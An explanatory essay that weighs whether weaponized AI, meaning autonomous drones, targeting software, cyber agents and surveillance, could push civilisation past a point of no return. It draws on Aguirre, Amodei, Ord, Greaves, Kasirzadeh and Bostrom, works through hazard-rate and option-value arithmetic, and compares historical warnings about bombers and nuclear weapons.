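# Whether weaponized AI is a threshold from which civilisation could not recover

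## The claim and its premises

Weaponized AI is artificial intelligence that people use to apply or direct force, to attack computer systems, or to watch and coerce a population. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads argue that such tools, once widespread, could lead to a collapse from which survivors never rebuild or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Critics answer that states have restricted terrible weapons before, that autocracies fall, and that societies repair even severe damage. The two sides often argue about different claims, because the best-known warnings are much weaker than the claim that civilisation could not recover.

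### Four kinds of weaponized AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger an attack when something matches a stored profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when. The definition does not require AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, along with the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Militaries have mostly used such systems against missiles, radars and warships, with an operator watching who can call off the attack.

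A strike on 6 July 2026 against the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia came closer to what people fear. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station, with no radio link back to them. The software in one drone chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found a hobbyist's minicomputer, on sale from $249, inside two of the drones. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) gives a more cautious account, in which people chose the petrol station as the target area and the software picked only the final aim point. A weapon that only locks on to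 a target chosen by a person falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so whether this drone qualifies depends on whether the petrol station counts as the target or as the area in which the software searched for one.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions which a person must still approve. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. The US admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by the Georgetown research centre CSET, says that "humans will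 always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true, but a thousand targets in a day averages one every minute and a half, and it is unclear how much thought goes into each approval at that pace.

Offensive cyber agents are AI systems that carry out attacks on computers with little human direction. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists cyber operations among the three uses that worry the organisation most, because AI could increase the scale of attacks and change their severity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI-led attacks have already happened on a large scale, some of them state-sponsored espionage. He thinks they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he has some hope that defence can keep up.

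Finally, AI surveillance is the use of AI to identify people, track them and interpret what they say and do. Amodei's example is China, where the government already uses it, including to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

### From "hard to close" to no way out

The campaign against autonomous weapons took its public form in two open letters from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that every significant military power could mass-produce them because they need no costly or rare raw materials, and that terrorists and dictators would get them in time. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain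 Conventional Weapons* (2017), signed by the heads of robotics and AI companies, among them Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, warned that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close".

The weak claim is that the weapons will be difficult to get rid of once they have spread. Humanitarian organisations still make it in much the same terms. The ICRC warns in its position paper that patterns of development and use "may become difficult to reverse", and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that the risks will be "far harder to contain" after wide deployment. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" in a joint warning. That is a different claim, because a society can cross a moral line, regret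 it and turn back.

The strong claim is that civilisation could fail to recover, whereas the weak claim concerns only the permanence of the weapons. Nobody has managed to recall the Kalashnikov, which has armed insurgents and tyrants for decades, yet civilisation has carried on. A weapon can therefore be permanent without doing permanent damage to the world. Anyone who makes the strong claim also needs to explain what AI weapons would do once they were here to stay.

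Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, supplied part of that account in 2020. He was writing for people who worry about existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives. He suspected that many of them considered autonomous weapons a side issue, and he gave them three reasons to reconsider.

One premise was that some autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if one person can use it to kill many people without an army's cooperation. He imagined small drones, each carrying an explosive charge, at $100 apiece. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. That would make the drones as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and far cheaper to develop. Critics replied at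 the time that a $100 drone flies about a hundred metres, that people would go indoors, and that hundreds of thousands of drones would require an industrial effort no terrorist group could manage. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were the more likely danger.

His second reason was war between major powers. Each side wants its own weapons to be predictable to itself and unpredictable to the enemy, and it also wants them to react fast. Put two such arsenals opposite each other, he argued, and they may escalate before anyone can intervene. He set this against the usual case for the machines, that they spare soldiers' lives. Suppose a war between human armies kills N soldiers and has a chance p of growing into a nuclear war that kills M people. Expected deaths are N + pM. Machines remove the N but, on Aguirre's assumption, raise the chance of escalation to q, so that expected deaths become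 qM. The machines then cost more lives than they save whenever

(q − p) > N / M.

Aguirre printed the difference between the two totals slightly wrongly, but the error doesn't affect his point. He put N, the number of soldiers, at tens of thousands at most and M, the number of nuclear dead, at one to seven billion. If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of escalation would cancel the benefit.

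The algebra is sound, but it cannot show that q is larger than p. One critic thought q might be smaller, since governments may find it easier to step back from a clash in which only machines are lost. But Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to start an offensive war. Both could be right, because the first argument is about the decision to escalate and the second is about the decision to begin.

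Aguirre's remaining reason was that he thought autonomous weapons would set a precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If states cannot agree to restrain an unpopular weapon, he reasoned, they are unlikely to restrain a race for something far more valuable.

This argument supports the claim that a weapon that is hard to remove makes catastrophe more likely, but not the claim that civilisation could not recover. Aguirre's worst outcomes came from nuclear war and AGI, and he did not argue that the survivors of a nuclear war would never rebuild. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper named after a campaign film about killer drones, is more sceptical about the drones themselves. Its conditions for a global catastrophe include drones that cost less than a dollar each, a hundredth of Aguirre's price,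 and defences that lag behind. On tyranny, Aguirre noted that autonomous weapons could help states use violence against their own citizens, but he thought it unclear whether this would make those states more or less stable.

### Amodei's four tools of tyranny

Amodei is much less hesitant on that last point. He published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, and Fortune reviewed it the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). The essay is about what he calls powerful AI, which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems that work together and are more capable than human experts. He starts by arguing that existing autocracies are limited because a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and people will refuse to do some things. AI would remove that limit,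 and Amodei lists the four tools that worry him most.

Millions or billions of fully autonomous armed drones, directed by powerful AI, could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. His main fear about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. (In January he described such weapons as still to come. The ICRC says they already exist, but its definition includes mines and ship defences, so they disagree less than it seems.) He also fears surveillance. AI that could break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so openly, and officials could crush disloyalty before it grew.

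In his account, propaganda would come from a personal AI agent that learns about someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape their opinions. He thinks this could amount to brainwashing many people, perhaps most. This is the most speculative of the four tools, because he extrapolates from the hold that today's chatbots have over some users. The fourth tool is a strategic adviser, a "virtual Bismarck" that would plan a ruler's diplomacy, research and military strategy and make the other three tools more effective.

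These tools could lead to lasting rule in two ways. One country might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and a lead could keep growing. Or several powers might hold each other in check while each represses its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Amodei concludes that such a government "would be very difficult to overthrow", since its citizens would have no powerful AI of their own. In the same section, he also writes of attempts to take people's freedom permanently and impose a totalitarian state "from which they can't escape". A government that is very difficult to overthrow is not necessarily inescapable, and he does not argue for the step from one to the other.

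Amodei's fear also differs from that of the open letters. The signatories feared weapons so cheap that everyone would have them, which points towards disorder. Amodei fears AI so scarce that one government, or a few, would control it, which points towards tyranny. He calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck. Weapons could be cheap and AI scarce at the same time, since a $249 computer can guide a drone while the AI that commands a billion drones would need data centres.

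He also has a commercial interest in being believed. Anthropic sells the technology he warns about, and two of his main remedies, denying chips to China and supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies, would help its business. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic and the department have since fallen into dispute. The article also reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, have accused Amodei of fearmongering. LeCun holds that Anthropic wants rules that would handicap its competitors. Amodei rejects the charge, and he includes AI companies in his list of dangerous actors, behind the Chinese Communist Party, the democracies that lead in AI, and other undemocratic states with large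 data centres.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's AI, which makes it an odd reason to arm the United States. Amodei's interest in the matter does not refute his argument, but it is a reason to want independent support for his forecasts of what powerful AI could do, since nearly everything in the section depends on them.

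### The argument in four premises

No single author makes the strong argument in full. The version below combines these sources and gives the main objection to each premise.

1. Governments and others will build these tools, and the tools will spread. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, presenting their paper at a conference, judged that too many autonomous weapons already exist, and that they are too useful, for a ban to win support. The ICRC objects that states have banned weapons before armies used them widely, as they did with blinding lasers.

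2. The tools escape the checks that contained earlier weapons, such as scarce materials, the political cost of dead soldiers and the need for people willing to obey. Aguirre's critics objected that defences improve along with attack, a point that Amodei accepts only where the defenders have AI of comparable power.

3. The tools can lead to the collapse of civilisation or to entrenched tyranny. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* objects that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, though it allows that autonomous weapons could contribute to one.

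4. At least one of those two states would have no way out. Here Amodei's own wording supplies the objection, since a regime that is "very difficult to overthrow" is one that somebody might still overthrow.

The first premise is the least speculative, at least for weapons. Drones with some autonomy are in use in Ukraine, though Salon estimates that they are a small share of the millions of drones both sides have deployed. Diplomacy has moved more slowly. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

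However, the argument has a gap between its last two premises. Suppose AI weapons could cause a collapse but not a lasting tyranny, and that survivors could rebuild after a collapse but could not escape a lasting tyranny. Premises 3 and 4 would then both be true, but the conclusion would not follow. It follows only if AI weapons could bring about a state that itself has no way out. The philosopher Toby Ord treats unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as separate classes of existential catastrophe, and a defender of the strong claim has to show, for one or the other, both that AI weapons could cause it and that it would be permanent. Evidence that AI could make wars more likely, for example, doesn't show that a dictatorship would last.

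## What irreversible and recoverable mean

Whether civilisation could recover from a collapse or a tyranny depends partly on what counts as recovery, and the word "irreversible" does little to settle that. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the idea and found that about three quarters never defined it. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separated its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses to clarify the debate on sustainable development. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), pointed out that because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible in some sense, even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work.

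In arguments about AI weapons, "irreversible" can describe at least four things: knowledge that nobody can unlearn, losses that nobody can make up for, situations that people can escape only with great difficulty, and situations that they can't escape at all. The claim that civilisation could not recover from weaponized AI is true only if it would lead to a situation of the last kind.

### From a published design to a perfect tyranny

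Suppose an engineer publishes a working design for a drone that picks its own targets. Within a day thousands of people have copies, and deleting the original doesn't remove them. Publication is irreversible in this sense, which is what the open letters referred to when they mentioned Pandora's box. But the design harms nobody until someone with parts, money and a motive builds the drone, and governments can still act on all three.

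Suppose a swarm of these drones kills the people of a city. Other people may move in, and after some decades the city may regain its former size, but the people who died can't be brought back. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that they differ in kind from anything one might offer in their place. He also points out that a permanent loss isn't necessarily serious, since a lost wisdom tooth doesn't grow back. The death of a city is both permanent and terrible, but the rest of civilisation could survive it and rebuild.

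An arms race is different again, because states can leave it with enough effort. Sunstein suspects that much of what people call irreversible lies on a continuum, where the useful question is how hard reversal would be. Ecologists say a system shows hysteresis when it does not return to its old state after the original pressure stops, and needs a larger push in the other direction. Arms races seem to work like this. Two states that armed themselves over a border dispute will not disarm merely because they settle it, since by then each fears the other's weapons. They also need verification, a way to check that the other side is keeping its promises. The difficulty depends on who disarms, because a state that disarms alone takes the whole risk, whereas both save money if they disarm together.

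A perfect tyranny would detect every conspiracy, depend on nobody who could refuse an order, and have no foreign enemies. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes something close to this in a thought experiment called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises a resistance and rationally hopes to win. In such a world, an active resistance would not be evidence that recovery was possible. People could also mistake a temporary dictatorship for a permanent one, because those living under a new dictatorship that looks permanent can never be certain that it is.

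Strictly speaking, though, every state has some chance of exit. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, but nobody would call extinction recoverable for that reason. "No exit" therefore has to mean that the chance of exit is extremely small, which leaves open how small it must be.

### Ord's three classes

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future that remains. He distinguishes extinction, which leaves a world without humans, from unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives the example of a catastrophe short of extinction that brings down civilisation and ruins the environment. According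 to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a worldwide collapse from which people recover is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Ord uses "unrecoverable" less strictly than the word suggests. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes him as writing that these outcomes need not be impossible to escape, nor last for millions of years. By his test, an outcome is an existential catastrophe if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely to slide into extinction or a further collapse than to fulfil its potential, and a "dark age" if all humanity's chances are still open. A tyranny that lasted 1,000 years and then gave way to free societies could therefore be a dark age.

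In another of Greaves's thought experiments, a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. She still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because she prefers to define the term by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. An event qualifies if it destroys a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, of the expected value of humanity's future. If rebels then overthrew the dictatorship, she would still call the takeover an existential catastrophe, and would call their victory an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as the takeover was bad.

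On Greaves's definition, humanity could recover from an existential catastrophe, though recovery would be unlikely. The definition seems a sensible way to decide what to guard against, since a 1% chance of recovery is little consolation. But showing that AI weapons could cause such a catastrophe is not enough to show that civilisation could not recover from it.

### Whether a threshold must be a single event

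Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that humanity may not cross a threshold on any particular day. She quotes Ord, who thinks of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. Its standard example is a superintelligent machine that pursues some goal, acquires the resources it needs, and overwhelms everybody who resists. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, each survivable, weaken society's ability to absorb shocks until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

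She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has spoiled public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread in democracies as well as autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments cannot restore order or coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack triggers these events, but a less damaged society might have repaired its grids and recovered.

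This is a plausible account of how a crisis could spread, and in it AI weapons and surveillance contribute to a catastrophe that neither would cause alone. It is less convincing about why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and she cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains why damage would spread fast and far, but not why survivors would be unable to repair it. The pandemic is also an odd example, since most economies recovered within a few years.

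Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as stated ends in collapse, but a tyranny could also develop by accumulation. She describes a cycle in which governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions weaken. No single camera or database would be the point of no return. If there was a threshold, people might not recognise it until long afterwards, and banning one type of weapon might do little to stop them crossing it. She therefore wants many bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, in addition to central control of the most advanced AI.

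### Recovery of what, and by when

A society can recover in one respect and not in another. If a war killed half of humanity and the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its old level in about 70 years. If the war killed 90%, this would take about 230 years. Technology might not recover even if the population did. Greaves gives an example of a catastrophe without extinction in which the survivors of a war or pandemic live at subsistence level and never regain an advanced civilisation. In a dystopia, population and technology could both flourish while nobody had any freedom.

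Values are harder to assess. Ord classifies dystopias by whether the people living in them want them, which allows that some might be popular. After several generations of the personalised propaganda that Amodei fears, people might not want to change their government. Anyone assessing whether their values had recovered would have to choose between the standards people held before the propaganda and the standards they hold now.

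A reasonable standard for civilisation's recovery is that people regain the ability to rebuild and to replace their rulers, whether or not the new society resembles the old one. Buhr and colleagues note that, similarly, not all scientists require an ecosystem to return to its earlier state before they call it recovered. Requiring the restoration of everything lost would settle the dispute trivially, because a single death would make recovery impossible.

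A definition of recovery also needs a time limit. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, calls a changed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural processes would take substantially longer than that to undo it. The panel's previous report instead compared the time needed to recover with the time it took to reach the changed state. That comparison works badly for politics, because a coup can take a day and any dictatorship that lasted longer would count as irreversible. Buhr and colleagues also describe two influential climate studies that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A 300-year tyranny would be irreversible on the political horizon but temporary on the ethical one.

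Neither label is wrong, but a writer who switches between them without saying so can make a long dictatorship sound eternal. 80,000 Hours distinguishes them. It thinks most forms of long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual, but would still cause immense suffering and be worth a substantial effort to avoid.

### How low the yearly chance must be

The hazard rate makes these time scales precise. It is the chance that a regime or condition ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Suppose the rate is 2% every year. The regime has a 98% chance of surviving the first year, 0.98 × 0.98 of surviving two, and so on. If h is the yearly rate, the chance of lasting t years is close to

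exp(−ht),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The time by which half of such regimes have ended is the value of t that makes this expression equal one half, which is about 0.693 divided by h.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half have ended within | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2 in a billion |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 50% |
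| 0.01% | about 7,000 years | 90% |
| 0.001% | about 70,000 years | 99% |

If 2% of such regimes end each year, half are gone within about 35 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs a yearly chance of ending of about 0.07%, some 29 times lower. Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow corresponds to the bottom row if humanity has 1,000 years left. If humanity has a million years left, a 1% total chance of overthrow means a yearly chance of about one in 100 million.

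None of these regimes is permanent, because at any constant rate above zero the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. A regime has a real chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard rate falls quickly enough. When the rate varies, the product ht in the formula becomes the sum of all the yearly rates so far. If the rate starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, that sum never exceeds about 0.58, so the regime has a 56% chance of never ending. A slower decline may not be enough. For example, if the yearly rate is 1 divided by the sum of 50 and the regime's age in years, it falls from one in 50 at the start to one in 100 after 50 years and one in 1,000 after 950. That regime has only about a 5% chance of reaching its thousandth year, and it will eventually end.

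The yearly risk of collapse must also stay low. A regime with a 0.07% chance of collapsing each year has a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If it also faces a crisis every 30 years, such as the death of a ruler, and each crisis has a 5% chance of bringing it down, its chance of lasting that long drops to about 9%. A "permanent" regime therefore needs a yearly risk that falls close to zero and stays there through every succession, war and quarrel among the rulers. Figures from past regimes cannot prove that this is impossible, since AI might remove what brought those regimes down. But anyone who predicts permanence has to explain what those causes were and how AI would remove all of them.

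The same arithmetic applies to a collapse if h is the yearly chance that survivors rebuild. Even if h were one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of rebuilding within 1,000 years and would almost certainly rebuild within 10,000, if they lived that long. If they also had a one in 10,000 chance of dying out each year, they would rebuild first about ten times out of eleven. A collapse is therefore unrecoverable only if something keeps the chance of rebuilding near zero, as a ruined environment might, or if the survivors are likely to die out before they rebuild.

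### What waiting is worth

Few people can estimate these rates with any confidence, but two papers explain why uncertainty about an irreversible step can itself be a reason to delay it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the owners preserve the forest, they can still change their minds and clear it later, but they cannot get it back once it is cut down. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

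Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose a government can deploy a new AI weapon. Deployment has a 0.9 probability of gaining 10 units of whatever the government cares about and a 0.1 probability of losing 200. Waiting loses 1 unit but reveals which outcome would occur, so the government can then deploy only if it would gain.

- Deploy now, with irreversible harm: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.
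- Wait, then decide: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.
- Deploy now, with harm that people can undo at a final loss of 5: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

If the harm is irreversible, waiting is better by 19. If people can undo it, deploying at once is slightly better than waiting. Only the size of the final loss differs between the two cases. Waiting is better in this example whenever the final loss multiplied by its probability exceeds what is lost by waiting, which means any final loss above 10. So the argument doesn't require the harm to be irreversible, because a harm that people could repair would be enough if the loss were still very large.

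The argument for waiting assumes that the government will learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for weapons. Engineers can test an autonomous drone on a range, but they may not learn how two rival swarms would interact in a war until one happens. A government that waits a year and learns nothing has still given up 1.

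A bigger problem is that waiting preserves nothing if a rival deploys anyway. Suppose that any harm would fall on everyone, whoever deploys first, as it might with accidental escalation between automated forces. If the rival is certain to deploy, the government learns the truth too late to use it. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 − 1 = −12, which is worse than deploying at once.

Yet the objection depends on being quite confident that the rival will deploy. If the rival deploys with probability r, waiting is worth 8 − 20r, which is better than −11 unless r is above 0.95. The threshold drops if coming second carries a penalty. With a penalty of 20, waiting is better only while r is below about 0.48. The penalty could be far larger if the rival might use its lead to impose the kind of rule that Amodei fears. Sunstein makes the same general point about environmental policy, where a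 measure against one irreversible harm may increase the risk of another. If restraint and deployment might each lead to an irreversible outcome, option value alone is not enough to choose between them.

The value of r also depends on what governments do. A government that deploys because it expects its rival to deploy gives the rival the same reason to hurry, whereas an agreement that both sides can verify would lower r for both.

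## Earlier technologies described as points of no return

People described bombers and nuclear weapons as points of no return before they said the same of AI weapons, and civilisation has so far survived both. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds little reassurance in this record. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

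The image of inventors drawing balls from an urn is too pessimistic because it implies that they draw blindly. Bostrom later adds textures that hint at the balls' colours and strings that connect some of the balls. Researchers could then try to develop protective technologies before the weapons they protect against, even if somebody eventually draws every ball.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion by sending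 a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this version of history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. The government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would try to remove the ingredients. They could hardly do without metal, but they could ban glass and seize batteries, and enforce the ban with informers, raids and on-the-spot executions.

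In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to make any more. The survivors would remember how to build the weapons, and the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

This gives a reason why survivors might repeatedly fail to rebuild, which Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating damage lacked. The reason applies less well to AI weapons. People who rebuild would have glass and batteries early on, but a drone that picks its own targets needs advanced chips, so they could recover most of an industrial civilisation before they faced the same weapon again.

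The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three parts. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, so many actors follow their own interests and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

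Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu, but still far short of what Ord means by an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but most of the paper uses the lower threshold. The main version could therefore be true even if civilisation would recover from every black ball in the urn.

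### The type that fits AI weapons

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
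| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | People go ahead with a technology whose danger nobody has noticed | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

A safe first strike is the example closest to real events. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that the other could not count on destroying, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived with relatively little damage. Each side would then have had a reason to attack just from fear that the other was about to.

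Physicists once had to rule out a case of Type 0. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and they were right. Scientists later calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

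Bostrom lists "vast swarms of killer drones" and artificial intelligence as possible black balls of Type 2a, which powerful states have an incentive to use. The open letters warned of something closer to Type 1, in which terrorists could buy the weapons too. Aguirre's own cost estimate supports Bostrom's classification. At $400 a death, killing 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, would cost roughly $500 billion, which only a very rich state could spend. Small groups could reach the same total only through some 12,000 attacks of the size Aguirre imagined, whereas a few hundred people acting alone would be enough in the "easy nukes" case. Drones would have to become much cheaper, or much harder to stop, to belong in Type 1.

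An accidental war between two automated forces would probably also be Type 2a. Bostrom reserves Type 0 for cases in which the actors would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated. Two governments that deploy systems they know might escalate, because they fear falling behind, have failed to coordinate.

Tyranny fits the scheme less well. In an endnote, Bostrom describes a special case of Type 2a in which rulers kill large parts of their own populations to keep power. They can do this because an AI police force can suppress any revolt and robots can replace the workers. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to kill, since the police would keep them safe and automation would make it cheap to keep everyone comfortable. This gives some reason to think massacre is less likely, but it doesn't address how long the rulers would stay in power.

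### Bombers, hydrogen bombs and a ten-year deadline

The typology says what a black ball would be like, but not how well people recognise one. Three famous warnings give some idea.

Baldwin (1932), by then a former prime minister (Airminded), told the House of Commons in *A Fear for the Future* that disarmament would not stop war. He predicted that an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an airfield "within the first five minutes of war" (Speakola, 1932). He said that nothing on earth could protect the man in the street, because "the bomber will always get through", and wondered whose morale would shatter first.

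Bombers did get through, killing more than 40,000 British civilians in the Blitz of 1940–41 and several hundred thousand Germans over the whole war. But the Blitz began a year into the war, and both countries went on fighting under the bombs. Defences also improved. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that in 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether new methods of defence had falsified his claim. Baldwin answered that there had been "valuable progress", which he could not describe in public. British scientists had begun secret work on radar the year before, so most people who still believed the forecast could not have known it was becoming outdated.

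Those who wanted to use bombers also overestimated them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told a Harvard audience that a post-war survey had found the strategic bombing estimates of Churchill's scientific adviser, F. A. Lindemann, to be ten times too high. Lindemann's rival Henry Tizard could say that bombing Germany had used more manpower than the damage justified.

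In a Tanner Lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled the fears of that period and wrote that "most of us did, unexpectedly, survive". He added that nuclear weapons arrived only a few years later and made the old visions of war even more plausible.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Bertrand Russell presented in London in July 1955, is the best-known warning that a war with many hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Albert Einstein and nine other scientists also signed it. The signatories were certain that states would use nuclear weapons in any future world war. They expected a ban on the bombs to fail once war broke out, because both sides would start making them again, and they concluded that governments had to renounce war itself.

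The Russell-Einstein Manifesto offered a stark choice between the end of war and the end of humanity. In the 71 years since, neither has happened. India and Pakistan even fought each other in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, without using them. This history counts against the choice as the manifesto framed it. It doesn't refute the manifesto's forecast, which was about a world war, because there has not been one.

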